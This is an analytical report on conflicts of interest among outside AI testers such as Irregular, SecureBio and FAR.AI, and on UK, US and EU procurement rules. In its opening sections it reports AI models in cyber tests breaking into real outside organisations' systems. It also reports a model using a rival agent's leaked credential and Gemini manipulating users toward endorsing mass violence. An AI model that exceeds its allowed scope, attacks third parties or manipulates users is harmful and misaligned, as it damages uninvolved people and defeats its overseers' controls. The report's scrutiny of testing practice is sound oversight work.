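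Irregular did not publish a total number of incidents, only a rate of fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations. Anthropic's figures are consistent with that rate, at six runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500, although some of those runs may not have been Irregular's. Irregular has not published how many simulations it ran, so the rate can't be converted into a total. If it ran a million, a rate just under one in 10,000 would mean almost 100 incidents. The developers' own counts add up to nine incidents: four from Anthropic, three from Google and one each from OpenAI and Meta. The number of victims could be smaller than nine, because Irregular wrote that different models had attacked the same website, or larger, because one of Anthropic's incidents spread to many computers.

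Security specialists harshly criticized the report. In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over 'spin' in AI hacking postmortem*, Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, said that "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident" and that outside readers could not check anything in the report. He noted that Irregular had explained the shared name in three ways: its staff had overlooked the real website, the website was too obscure to find, and new websites can appear after a test is written. Irregular did not make clear which had happened. A check before each test would catch new websites, but it would not help if staff had missed an existing one.

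Other critics questioned Irregular's competence. The company had written that monitoring was difficult because a test of hacking skill fills the logs with suspicious activity, and because the break-ins usually came hundreds of steps into a run. Justin Elze of the security consultancy TrustedSec said that this "is essentially the job they're supposed to be performing". This is a good point, although Anthropic had records of its own runs and also missed the break-ins until it looked for them.

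The Record unfairly reported that Irregular had not indicated whether the affected third parties knew about the break-ins. In the version of the report on its website, Irregular wrote that it had ensured they were notified, but did not say who contacted them or when.

Irregular's judgement of its clients' models may matter more to a government than the number of incidents. Irregular wrote that the shared-name scenario revealed nothing particularly notable about any specific model's behaviour, since most frontier models found the website easy to exploit. Anthropic initially took a similar view of its incidents, describing them as closer to an operational failure than a model failure, but changed its mind after a longer investigation. Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked the website in the shared-name scenario after recognising that the company was real, which Anthropic now called reckless. Anthropic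 was more worried about Claude Mythos 5, the model in the 15-computer case. In a simulated version of that test, Mythos 5 took severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models.

Irregular had less time than Anthropic to reach its view and could not have run all of Anthropic's experiments. It also had reasons to play the matter down, since alarming conclusions about a client's model would have embarrassed the client and drawn more attention to Irregular's own error. Nothing shows that these reasons influenced what it wrote, but a government reading a contractor's opinion of a developer's model would have had no way to tell whether they had.

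Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of its four incidents. The agreement runs for an initial eight weeks and gives METR broad access to records and to staff, who may share confidential information. The investigation should produce a better account of Anthropic's incidents than any company's own report, but it would not cover Irregular's records on OpenAI, Meta and Google. None of the companies has announced an independent review that would cover all four companies.

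### What a tester with several clients owes to each

When a test goes wrong, the tester should tell the client whose model was involved. If it uses similar environments for other clients, it also has to warn them, because their tests may well have the same fault. It can usually do this without identifying the first client. OpenAI wrote on 4 August that Irregular had told it about related incidents involving other labs. Only Anthropic's incidents were public then, so OpenAI probably knew before outsiders did that at least one more rival had a problem. OpenAI did not say whether Irregular had named any of the labs.

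The organisations whose systems the models broke into have the strongest claim to be told, because they never agreed to take part. Anthropic directly contacted the three in its own cases, and Google and Irregular both said that affected organisations had been informed. But each developer knows only what its own model did, so only Irregular could have told the owner of the website with the shared name how many models had attacked it, when, and for how long the risk had lasted. It is not known whether Irregular did so.

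Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and Irregular did not respond when Martin asked whether law enforcement had contacted them. The Record reported in August that neither Irregular nor its clients had publicly said whether regulators knew about the failures. A Google spokesperson said in September that the company had "notified authorities", but did not say which ones. It is unclear which authorities should be notified. Irregular has offices in Israel and the United States, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), its four clients are American, and the location of most of the victims is not public.

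A developer has good reasons to want a tester to keep quiet. Competitors would value knowing that an unreleased model exists and how well it attacks computer networks. Test transcripts may also expose weaknesses in a victim's systems, which is why Anthropic withheld most of its own. Irregular has called for developers and testers to agree, before a test begins, on a framework for sharing transcripts when something goes wrong. That is sensible, because a tester that has to negotiate with four legal departments during an incident will be slow.

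Disclosure is harder when the mistake is the tester's own. Irregular's contracts with developers are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether they prevented it from publishing the number of developers affected. Publishing the number could also have exposed a client. By August, three developers had come forward. If Irregular had announced that four were affected, reporters would have asked who the fourth was, and ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of 'misconfigurations'* had noted that Irregular's website listed Google as a customer.

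This is a fair defence of Irregular's silence, but it also shows the problem with the arrangement. Google's decision not to publish limited what Irregular felt able to reveal about its own error, or at least gave it a reason to reveal less. Other clients and governments had an interest in knowing how serious the error was, but they had to rely on the developer that was least willing to talk. A contract could avoid this by letting the tester publish the number and nature of its own failures after a fixed period, without naming clients or describing their models. Some readers would still guess the names, but the developers would have accepted that risk when they signed.

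AISI faced a similar choice in the same fortnight and disclosed more. On 25 July it began a cyber test with models from two developers and deliberately allowed internet access. Its monitoring detected unusual activity on 28 July, and staff contained it within about an hour. AISI counted 19 events in which a model went beyond the test's limits. Two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and Martin identified the other developer's model as Anthropic's Mythos 5. In one event, GPT-5.6 Sol used an access credential that the other developer's agent had left where anyone could find it. Such contact between rivals' models would be much less likely if each developer had a separate tester.

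AISI published a technical report that named the models, counted the events and gave times, and it promised an independent review. It was slower than Irregular to notify the developer, telling OpenAI on 3 August, six days after detecting the problem, while Irregular had taken two days to pass on what Anthropic had told it. AISI does not depend on developers for its income, and its report shows that a tester can name two developers at once and keep working with both. OpenAI said afterwards that it looked forward to continuing the collaboration.

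### Whether any government client knew

Nevo told Globes in September that Irregular also worked with governments, and Calcalist names the UK government among those for which the company has built testing infrastructure. Irregular's last known contract with AISI ended in June 2025, before the earliest known incident. The company may have done later government work that is not public.

There appears to be no public evidence of whether Irregular warned any government about the faulty environment. Its August report refers only to customers, partners and affected parties. The September statements about who learned what in late July refer to AI developers. AISI disclosed its own incident in detail but does not appear to have commented publicly on Irregular's. From 30 July onwards, governments could have learned about Anthropic's tests from the news, but not about whatever Irregular had built for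 them.

A government would have had at least two reasons to want a direct warning. The first is that Irregular may have reused parts of its environments. In 2024 AISI paid Irregular to write a set of misuse tests. If any of them ran on similar infrastructure, AISI would have needed to check for the same open connection. No source indicates that any did, and the problem in AISI's own July test had a different cause.

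The second reason is that a government institute reading a developer's safety report may give some weight to an outside specialist's test of the model's hacking skills. If the model had internet access in a test that was supposed to be sealed, the score may not measure what the developer says it does. The model might do better because it could look things up online, or worse because it wasted hours on the wrong target. The effect on most scores is probably small, since models rarely left the simulation, but internet access can change a run even if the model doesn't break into anything. Irregular has not published corrected scores or said whether any need correcting.

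The older AISI contract documents that DSIT has published did not clearly require suppliers to report failures in their work for other clients. General confidentiality terms would not necessarily cover a break-in during a test for Google, even if the same staff had used the same tools for a ministry a month earlier.

### Depending on one supplier

One company had built cyber exercises for all four developers, with the same kind of mistake in its internet controls. Good cyber results from all four were therefore less independent than an observer might have assumed, given that the developers compete with one another. Engineers call a shared fault like this a common-cause failure, and it is the usual argument against buying every backup generator from one manufacturer. The same argument applies to a government that draws conclusions about a whole industry from one contractor's tests.

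Sharing a supplier also had an advantage in this case. Once Anthropic had found the problem, Irregular could search its other clients' tests for it, and OpenAI, Google and Meta knew within days. With four unrelated testers, a mistake or a discovery at one would probably not have reached the others. Still, the first six months are evidence against the shared arrangement, because Irregular was best placed to see the pattern across all four clients and missed it.

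A pause also causes more disruption when everyone uses the same firm. Irregular paused the affected evaluations after the failures came to light, and Anthropic had already stopped all its cyber tests. If a government had also been waiting for results from Irregular, it would have faced the same delay. Developers under pressure to release a model might then have tested it less, or tested it themselves.

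OpenAI and Anthropic said in August that they were still working with Irregular, according to Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines* (2026). The article cited CNBC's description of Irregular as one of the few organisations able to run advanced cyber tests on AI models. CNBC's other two examples were METR and Apollo Research. Nevo said that Irregular had lost no clients and that its relationships with them had grown stronger because they wanted it to lead joint research on safer testing. The day after publishing his interview, Globes reported that Irregular was raising money at a valuation of $1.5 billion, more than three times the figure reported a year earlier, although the round was not final.

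Irregular seems to have lost no business over the failures. A charitable explanation is that it now knows more than most about how such tests fail, and clients who dismissed it would lose that knowledge. But clients also had so few alternatives that they had little choice but to keep it. In most markets, a supplier whose mistake led to break-ins at several outside organisations would expect to lose some business, and the fear of that is a large part of what keeps suppliers careful.

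The developers have tightened their own controls. Anthropic has set requirements that outside partners must meet before they run unreleased models without the usual cyber safeguards. OpenAI said it would review how it approves internet access, sets expectations for monitoring and handles notification when a test goes wrong. Google changed its testing processes with Irregular, according to Business Today's *Now, Google Gemini becomes latest AI model to break out*. Each of these measures applies only between one developer and its supplier. A government that uses the same supplier would have to write its own rules, and would first need to know who the other clients were.

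## SecureBio, OpenAI and the US government's biological tests

SecureBio has been more open than Irregular about whom it works for. *2025 in Review* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026), written by the heads of the organisation and its AI team, describes assessments and licences for several frontier developers, a research contract with the US government and a part in a European one. The review gives no amounts, so a government that hires SecureBio can find out that it has developers as clients, but not how much it depends on them. In April 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 after both SecureBio and the US government had tested it. SecureBio already had an agreement to write biological tests for the government.

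### CAISI's agreements for chemical and biological tests

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the US counterpart of the UK AI Security Institute. It is part of NIST, the standards agency of the Department of Commerce, and was called the US AI Safety Institute until mid-2025. Under that name, it invited bids to develop tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities. GovSignals' copy of the notice, *Develop Evaluations and Benchmarks for Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities*, gives a deadline of 17 June 2025. On 14 August NIST chose five organisations: the research institute Battelle, the consulting firms Deloitte and Frontier Design Group, SecureBio, and Signature Science, a scientific consultancy in Texas.

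Each of the five holds a basic ordering agreement, which sets terms for purchases the government may never make. The government uses such agreements when it does not yet know what it will need, in what quantity or at what price, according to Federal Compass' *AI Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities BOA*. Once the terms are in place, CAISI can order specific work quickly. A holder receives no money under the agreement until CAISI places an order.

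The award notice, republished by GovContractFinder (2025), gives a "total agreement ceiling value" of $3 million. This limit on orders probably covers all five agreements together, although Federal Compass lists the full $3 million as SecureBio's own ceiling. If the five organisations share it, the average is $600,000 each. The agreements ran for a year from 18 August 2025, and CAISI could extend them for up to four more years, one year at a time.

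Federal Compass lists one order to SecureBio, for $331,800 on 17 October 2025. That is 11% of the ceiling and roughly the size of the UK's early contracts with Trail of Bits and Gryphon Scientific. Mueller and Donoughe describe the work only as "Bio R&D". Signature Science (2025) announced its own selection four days after SecureBio's order but did not mention receiving an order.

Like SecureBio, Signature Science is one of the five contractors and works with developers. It started selling AI safety services in 2023. It runs laboratory uplift studies and offers "red teaming", in which its chemical and biological threat experts work with developers by playing attackers. It did not name those developers. It said that CAISI would use its contractors' expertise to test models before release, so contractors with developer clients may help the government judge those clients' products.

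### What developers get from SecureBio

Developers hire SecureBio for more than pre-release assessments. Mueller and Donoughe wrote that it had also done quality control on evaluations and run "expert baselining", in which human specialists take a test so that a lab can compare its model with them. It licensed its own tests to several labs. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose founders include OpenAI and Anthropic (the review calls it the "Foundation Model Forum"), gave it grants for research on AI agents and operational security. It also has a multi-year grant from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, so some of its income does not come from developers.

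The licences matter for SecureBio's independence because a lab that kept getting inconvenient results from its tests could let its licence lapse and switch to another supplier or write its own tests. Having several licensees makes SecureBio less dependent on any one company, though not on the industry.

SecureBio has also helped shape some of the models by giving labs data sets and lists of dangerous biological topics, which the labs used to filter their training data. Mueller and Donoughe wrote that this material fed directly into the design of several frontier models. They did not name the labs, so it is unclear whether OpenAI was one of them. This is useful safety work, and few organisations could do it as well. But if SecureBio later tests one of those models, a low score on dangerous biology would also reflect well on the filtering it helped with.

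OpenAI also runs SecureBio's questions itself. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the model, describes a set of 350 virology questions from SecureBio. The 36 virologists SecureBio recruited averaged 22.1%. OpenAI estimated that an expert at the 80th percentile would score 31%, and used that score as an indicative threshold for deciding whether a model belongs in its "High" category for biological risk. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 55.5%.

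That was one of four tests behind the "High" decision. OpenAI adapted another from a FutureHouse data set and built a third with Gryphon Scientific. The UK government hired both organisations in early 2024. Three of OpenAI's four tests therefore use material from organisations that have also worked for the UK or US government. This isn't improper, and good test questions are hard to write. But questions from a shared source carry the same common-cause risk as Irregular's tests, so if a government used them and got the same answer as OpenAI, the match would be weaker evidence than it seemed.

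### The assessments of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol

SecureBio had access to two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026. OpenAI had switched off its filters, but the model still often refused requests. In ABLE, a nine-part exercise in designing proteins with specialised AI tools, it refused so often that SecureBio struggled to draw conclusions. It refused 23% of attempts at a DNA-screening task in full or in part, but usually gave a partly correct answer anyway. SecureBio thought the model was probably of limited value to novices because it kept to general concepts, but that it might help experienced people find the bottlenecks in a project and choose design tools.

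CAISI had better access to GPT-5.5 than SecureBio did. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), CAISI received a version representative of the one OpenAI planned to launch and another with reduced refusals for biological testing. SecureBio did not get similar access until the next model, when OpenAI gave it the railfree version of GPT-5.6 Sol.

SecureBio gave GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol the same four knowledge tests. The scores for GPT-5.5 come from SecureBio's report, and those for GPT-5.6 Sol come from OpenAI's summary of the strongest configurations SecureBio tested.

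| Test | Subject | GPT-5.5 before release | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Practical laboratory virology | 52.0% | 53.5% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Basic methods of a molecular biology laboratory | 56.2% | 60.0% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Work on the viruses of most concern for misuse | 64.7% | 68.4% |
| World-Class Bio | Knowledge that only a few specialists hold | 53.2% | 68.3% |

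The jump in the last row is partly an effect of measurement. SecureBio's score for GPT-5.5 on World-Class Bio had risen to 59.7% by the time it assessed GPT-5.6 Sol, so the gain is about nine percentage points instead of fifteen. SecureBio had planned to rerun its tests on the released version of GPT-5.5, which differed slightly from the versions it first tested. The higher score may come from that difference or from better elicitation, and a government that watches for sudden jumps between models would want to know which.

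The gains were smaller on longer tasks. In ReproBAIT, a model rebuilds a published biological AI tool from the paper that describes it. The railfree version of GPT-5.6 Sol reached 85% of the original tools' performance, compared with 82% for GPT-5.5. SecureBio found that GPT-5.6 Sol still needed human input because of weaknesses in its judgement.

It is not clear who paid for either assessment. SecureBio did not mention payment in its report on GPT-5.5 or in its online summary of the GPT-5.6 Sol report, although the longer technical report may do so. OpenAI's accounts of the assessments do not mention it either. After both assessments, SecureBio published principles that commit it to disclosing funding, or the lack of it, in every public report, so it may have closed this gap.

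SecureBio published an account of each assessment, and OpenAI summarised both in its system cards. OpenAI's summary for GPT-5.5 includes SecureBio's caveat about highly motivated users but omits its observation that rewording a prompt could weaken the model's refusals. The summary for GPT-5.6 Sol omits the 66% refusal rate, which SecureBio perhaps measured too late for the card. It does report SecureBio's conclusion that the model could give "substantial uplift to some actors", which is stronger than the wording in SecureBio's own summary. OpenAI doesn't seem to have cut only the bad news, but someone who read only its cards would have missed some of it.

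Much less is public about CAISI's biological test of GPT-5.5. OpenAI wrote that CAISI and other government partners had examined whether the model could help biology experts in hypothetical scenarios relevant to national security. They found no sign of a broad increase in dangerous abilities compared with a version of GPT-5 that does not refuse requests. OpenAI gave no scores and did not describe the tasks, so it is unclear whether CAISI used anything SecureBio had written for it. If it did, the two outside tests of GPT-5.5 were less independent of each other than they appeared. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's section on biological capabilities reports only one outside assessment, SecureBio's.

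### SecureBio's own safeguards

SecureBio refuses payment that depends on results and lets no developer control its research organisationally or financially. A developer can still decide not to commission another assessment after an unwelcome one. Disclosure of funding helps readers account for this only roughly, because a statement that OpenAI had covered the costs would not show whether OpenAI provided 2% or 40% of SecureBio's income.

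SecureBio uses canary strings and its holdout set to catch developers that train on its tests. Canary strings are unusual pieces of text that make it possible to check whether a test has leaked. SecureBio shares the holdout set with no "external entities", which on a plain reading includes CAISI. If SecureBio used the holdout set in work for the government, officials would therefore have to trust its word on the results.

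When SecureBio runs a private test for a developer, it withholds the solutions and the scores on individual tasks. This protection is weaker for tests that developers run themselves. OpenAI presumably needs both the questions and a way to mark the answers to use SecureBio's virology set. SecureBio then has to rely on its rule that firms may not train on any part of its tests. It says its procedures would prevent harmful misuse even if a firm broke that rule, but does not explain how.

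None of these measures limits what SecureBio staff remember from their work for other clients. A biologist who has spent months on scenarios for CAISI could start testing an unreleased OpenAI model the next week, and would find it hard not to think of one while working on the other. The principles do not mention separate teams for different clients, though SecureBio's longer conflict-of-interest policy may cover this.

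The ban on redacting unfavourable results partly protects the findings from a client's lawyers, but companies can still define confidential business information broadly. SecureBio partly makes up for this by stating whether any redaction materially affects its conclusions. It also withholds material it considers too dangerous to publish, based on a fixed set of forbidden topics, consultation with academics, civil society and governments, or both. A government client could therefore influence what the public sees, probably for good reasons, but readers could not check those reasons.

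SecureBio publishes its own report alongside the company's to prevent the company from quoting its findings out of context. It promises a separate report or statement "where public disclosure is appropriate", and elsewhere writes that it will publish separately when this is necessary and helpful. SecureBio decides when these conditions are met, so a developer that wanted to keep findings private could try to persuade it not to publish. SecureBio used this discretion well when it published GPT-5.6 Sol's poor refusal rate.

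### The US rule on organizational conflicts of interest

Under US procurement law, a contractor has an organizational conflict of interest when its other work could bias its advice or give it an unfair advantage. Subpart 9.5 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main rulebook for federal purchases, sets out how contracting officers should identify, evaluate and resolve these conflicts. The subpart applies to nonprofits as well as companies. It is not limited to any kind of purchase, so CAISI's use of simplified procedures for its biological agreements did not exempt them. According to the subpart, conflicts are more likely in consulting and other professional services, the category in which NIST placed this work.

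Lawyers divide these conflicts into three types, which the Federal Register (2010) traces to a 1995 decision on Aetna Government Health Plans. A contractor has impaired objectivity if its other interests could bias the judgement the government is paying for, as when it would be assessing its own product. Biased ground rules arise when a contractor helps write the requirements for a later contract and can tilt them in its favour. Unequal access to information arises when a contractor's government work gives it non-public information that is an advantage over rivals for another contract.

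The regulation has hardly changed since the 1960s, according to the law firm Steptoe's *FAR Council Issues Proposed OCI FAR Rule*. Most of the guidance comes from bid protests, in which companies challenge a contract award before the Government Accountability Office or the Court of Federal Claims. Congress passed a law in 2022 to modernise the rules, and on 15 January 2025 the Department of Defense, the General Services Administration and NASA published a draft in the Federal Register, *Preventing Organizational Conflicts of Interest in Federal Acquisition*. The draft would have added definitions of the three types of conflict to the regulation. It would also have moved the subject from the part on contractors' qualifications to the part on business ethics, where the law firm Haynes Boone's *Preventing the Fox from Guarding the Henhouse* suggests it fits better.

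In 2025, after the draft was written, the Trump administration ordered a rewrite of the whole regulation. As the law firm Wiley explains in *Decoding the FAR Rewrite*, agencies first adopt the new text as a departure from the official regulation, and formal rulemaking comes later. Two versions are therefore in use at once. The rewritten part on ethics does not include the new conflict rule. The Department of Commerce's *PM 2026-06 FAR RFO Deviation* (2025) leaves that rule to "subsequent policy", and Fox Rothschild's *Revolutionary FAR Overhaul* reports the same plan for the whole government.

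The CAISI agreements and SecureBio's order most likely came under the old Subpart 9.5. NIST chose the five organisations a week before the government released its model text for the rewritten Part 9 on 21 August 2025, and SecureBio's order came three months before Commerce's own version became compulsory for its contracting officers on 15 January 2026. The 13 March 2026 edition of the official regulation still contained the subpart, but a newer CAISI order would follow Commerce's text, whose wording may differ. The three types should still apply, because they come from decisions in individual disputes, not from the regulation's wording.

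### Applying the rule to SecureBio

Impaired objectivity is the type of conflict that fits SecureBio best, and how serious it is depends on what CAISI orders. If SecureBio only writes questions, its business with OpenAI gives it little reason to write them badly, and CAISI's staff can check them. The risk is higher if CAISI asks SecureBio to decide whether OpenAI's model has crossed a danger line, because it would be judging a company that runs SecureBio's tests and gives it early access to models. The risk would be higher still if SecureBio had helped to filter the model's training data. SecureBio would also have a more ordinary commercial interest if CAISI asked which existing tests to adopt, because it sells licences in that market.

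If SecureBio wrote the specification for a large CAISI testing contract and then bid for it against Battelle or Deloitte, biased ground rules would be a clear problem. Contracting officers usually handle this by keeping whoever wrote the specification out of the competition. A less familiar version is more likely. SecureBio briefed CAISI staff who were working on biological standards, and it builds tests that CAISI could turn into a reference for the industry. If developers then had to show good results on tests like SecureBio's, its licences would become more valuable. The rule against biased ground rules may not cover that advantage, because it is meant to keep competition for federal contracts fair, and developers buy the licences with their own money.

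The Federal Acquisition Regulation's rule on unequal access to information addresses the real worry even less well, because it defines an unfair advantage in terms of a company competing for a federal contract. SecureBio knows things about unreleased models that its rivals for CAISI's orders may not, but it learned them from developers, not from the government, and that knowledge is a large part of why CAISI would want to hire it. The government should fear that a contractor will reveal to OpenAI what CAISI tests for, so that OpenAI can prepare its next model. OpenAI isn't competing with Battelle for CAISI's orders, so secrecy terms would have to cover that leak. A breach would be hard to detect, because a model that had trained on similar questions would look safer or more able than it was.

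The bid-protest system is also a poor way to find such conflicts because it relies on a losing bidder to complain. Some of the other bidders for this work are likely to sell to developers too, as Signature Science does, and they would have little reason to argue that having developer clients disqualifies a tester.

Some of the usual remedies for conflicts of interest would be harder for SecureBio to adopt than others. The law firm Schwabe's *Understanding the Proposed Updates to Organizational Conflict of Interest Rules* lists disclosure, firewalls and, if necessary, removing the conflicting interest. SecureBio has already disclosed most of the relevant information, apart from the amounts of money involved. A firewall would require separate experts for government and developer work. That is easier now that SecureBio's AI team has tripled in size, but three people did all the expert questioning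 of GPT-5.5, and there may not be many others with their skills. Giving up developer clients would remove the conflict, but SecureBio would also lose much of the experience that makes it worth hiring.

Because CAISI signed five agreements, it has a cheaper option. It could have SecureBio write a test and ask one of the other four organisations, or its own staff, to run it on OpenAI's models and interpret the scores. CAISI would first need to check Signature Science's work with developers, and perhaps that of the other three. Splitting the work would cost more and take longer than having SecureBio do both parts, and the second organisation might understand the questions less well than their author. But the government would still get a judgement from someone who does not license tests to OpenAI.

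It is unclear whether CAISI asked bidders about their developer clients. The text of its notice calls for expertise in AI safety, testing methods, chemistry and biology, and does not mention conflicts of interest. Any specific clause on conflicts would be in the request for quotation or one of the four amendments that came with the notice, or in the individual orders. Even without such a clause, Subpart 9.5 would have required a contracting officer to look for conflicts before the award. But the officer would have had to know, or ask, which AI companies each bidder worked for, and in the summer of 2025 SecureBio had not yet published its account of that year's clients.

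## The European Commission's contractors and its independence rule

The European Union buys AI tests from some of the same contractors as the UK and the United States. As far as is publicly known, it is the only one of the three with a rule that specifically addresses AI testers' contracts with developers. The European Commission, the EU's executive, adopted the rule on 20 July 2026, about six months after hiring contractors to help it test models. The rule applies to experts the Commission appoints to carry out official evaluations, but it is less clear how far it applies to the contractors hired earlier.

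The Commission's tests can have more serious consequences for a developer than British or American ones. According to Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026), Britain's AISI and America's CAISI operate on a voluntary basis, while the Commission's AI Office was due to gain binding powers over frontier developers on 2 August 2026. Under the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, the Commission can demand access to a model, ask the company to restrict its availability, and impose fines, so the company has reason to look closely at who tested its model.

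### Six contracts for about €9 million

The AI Office advertised for outside help in 2025. Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* put the tender at €9,080,000, and BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* reported that the money came from the Digital Europe Programme, an EU fund. The office split the work into six lots, which organisations could bid for separately. The budgets below come from *Your AI Safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M* by SamuelK (2025), who works for a company that helps organisations bid for EU contracts. The AI Office set these budgets before it received any bids, so the signed contracts may be worth less.

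| Lot | Subject | Budget | Contractors that have announced a role |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | €1.8 million | FAR.AI (lead), SecureBio, SaferAI and three subcontractors |
| 2 | Cyberattacks | €2 million | None known |
| 3 | Loss of control over AI systems | €1.8 million | None known |
| 4 | Harmful manipulation | €1.2 million | FAR.AI, as a subcontractor; lead not known |
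| 5 | Sociotechnical risks, such as discrimination | €1.2 million | Technopolis Group and partners |
| 6 | Software for testing AI agents | €1.08 million | None known |

The gaps in the last column matter most for the cyber and loss-of-control lots, because firms that specialise in those subjects often work for developers. Readers can't tell whether the Commission shares a supplier for cyberattack evaluations with OpenAI or Anthropic without knowing who won lot 2.

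The first five lots involve similar tasks. In its tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, the European Commission asked contractors to hold workshops with the AI Office and produce a model of each risk, scenarios in which it might occur and thresholds for concern. The contractors also have to write new tests, fit existing public tests into the same framework and draw up a standard procedure for reporting results. They will brief the office regularly on new models and incidents. The office can also order more complex work, including uplift studies and red-teaming.

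SamuelK complained that tenders like this usually went to "the same standard consultants", who knew the paperwork but not the subject. Of the known winners, a group of AI safety specialists took the first lot, and a policy consultancy, Technopolis Group, will do the sociotechnical work until the end of 2028. Its partners include the Dutch research organisation TNO, Algorithm Audit and academics from Leiden and Oxford. Technopolis had already helped the AI Office prepare its voluntary code of practice for developers, and will now design a "technical compliance toolkit" for the same office. Any bias Technopolis has could therefore be towards the Commission's own approach, since it may find it awkward to report that a code it worked on leaves out an important risk. Technopolis's announcement does not mention work for developers.

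### The consortium on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks

FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit founded in 2022, leads the work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. In *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026), FAR.AI promised the AI Office threat models, tests and assessments of frontier models over three years. SecureBio covers biological threats, and SaferAI, the Paris group that reviewed AISI's methods, covers governance and risk modelling. The subcontractors are GovAI for threat modelling, Nemesys Insights for weapons expertise, and Equistamp for building the tests.

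SecureBio (2026) describes the same three as members of the consortium, not subcontractors, which may affect which organisations had to satisfy the Commission's conditions. SamuelK shared an AI chatbot's summary of the tender, which said that a subcontractor could come from a country whose organisations could not bid, but would still face checks on sanctions and exclusions. The summary is weak evidence about the terms, but a conflict check that covered only the lead bidder would miss half or more of the people doing the work.

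SecureBio is the member whose ties to developers are best documented, since it tests models for OpenAI and licenses its tests to several labs. FAR.AI has dealt with at least one developer, Google. Founders Pledge reports that FAR.AI's persuasion test found that Google's Gemini would manipulate users into endorsing mass violence, although it refused the same request when testers made it directly. After FAR.AI disclosed this, Google built its own manipulation tests and cut Gemini's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points. Founders Pledge does not mention any payment from Google, and FAR.AI was at least willing to report an embarrassing result. Neither FAR.AI's announcement nor SecureBio's lists any member's developer clients, so they don't show how many of the six organisations have any.

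The consortium's budget gives the Commission little leverage over its members' work for developers. Spread evenly over three years and six organisations, €1.8 million comes to €100,000 a year each. A specialist would be unlikely to give up its developer clients for that amount, and the Commission might have received few good bids if it had asked bidders to do so.

Donors are also paying for some of the Commission's tests. Founders Pledge, which directs donors' money to charities, gave FAR.AI $500,000 for the manipulation tests it is writing for the AI Office's consortium, and gave Apart Research $200,000 for a six-month task force on the same subject. Together, the grants equal roughly half the budget of the manipulation lot. Founders Pledge said the nonprofits needed money before the August deadline because the AI Office lacked the capacity to do the work. The grants make the testers less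 dependent on developers, but they also mean that a regulator with the power to fine some of the world's richest companies relies partly on charity to prepare its tests. A conflict check limited to contracts with developers would also miss a donor with a stake in a developer.

### Tests that are "private to the Commission"

The AI Office wanted the new tests to be "private to the Commission", presumably so that developers could not train on them, but did not define the phrase in the notice. The requirement appears stricter than the licence in Faculty's second UK contract, which let Faculty reuse what it wrote unless AISI refused. But as in the UK and US cases, it can't limit what the contractors' staff remember when they work for a developer.

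Some of the Commission's framework will not be private. SecureBio plans to supply ready-made tests, including the Virology Capabilities Test, on which it has already scored OpenAI's models. It will also write custom tests for biological threats that the existing ones don't cover, and compare models with human experts to calibrate the results. If the Commission ran the virology test on an OpenAI model, it would mostly be checking an already published score. That is worth doing, since the score might be wrong, but it would reveal little about dangers the test doesn't cover.

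With both public and private tests, officials could compare a model's scores for signs that it was trained on the public test, as SecureBio does with its holdout set. SecureBio's comparisons with human experts could help show whether the two sets were equally difficult.

The tender notice contains no clause on conflicts of interest, but it is only a short summary, and such a clause would more naturally appear in the full specifications or the contracts. The EU's general spending rules also cover conflicts of interest but, like the UK's Core Terms, are unlikely to settle whether a testing company may work for a frontier developer.

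### What the Commission must consider before appointing an expert

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out in detail how official evaluations work. The AI Act calls a company that develops an AI model and puts it on the market a "provider", a term that includes the frontier developers. Under Article 3 of the regulation, the Commission has to assess whether an expert is independent of any provider before relying on that expert to evaluate a model. Officials must take three things into account:

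- shared ownership, governance, management, personnel or resources
- any earlier appointment to carry out evaluations for the Commission
- contracts with the provider whose model is under test, or with any other provider, over at least the 12 months before the evaluation

The last item creates a look-back period, and contracts from that period count when the Commission assesses an expert's independence. The Commission must consider these contracts, but it could still appoint an expert who had a large contract with the company under investigation. Article 3 does not require the Commission to publish its reasons or to limit how much income an expert may have earned from providers. The article also does not rank the factors, so an official could treat a shared director and a small consulting job as equally serious.

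Twelve months is the minimum. Officials can look further back, which would make sense for an expert that had helped design a model's safeguards two years earlier. The rule also covers contracts with rival developers, which is sensible because an expert paid by Google might be too lenient to Google or too hard on OpenAI.

It is less clear why an assessment of independence from providers should consider earlier work for the Commission. Repeated appointments might make experts reluctant to disappoint officials, or give them knowledge that a provider would pay for. The article does not specify whether an earlier appointment should count for or against an expert. If officials always counted it against them, they would gradually exclude the experts with the most experience of the work.

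Each expert must make a declaration of interest covering anything that might compromise their independence, or might reasonably appear to, including relevant facts about close family members. They must also remain independent throughout the appointment, protect confidential information and maintain proper security measures.

The company whose model is being tested can object in writing if it thinks the expert does not meet the legal criteria. The Commission may then end the appointment, but only if the objection proves "manifestly and unequivocally" that the expert does not meet them. (The clause on ending appointments refers to objections made under paragraph 4 of the article, but they are in paragraph 5, which looks like a drafting error.) The Commission may also dismiss an expert whose circumstances change enough to put their independence in serious doubt, or whose security fails.

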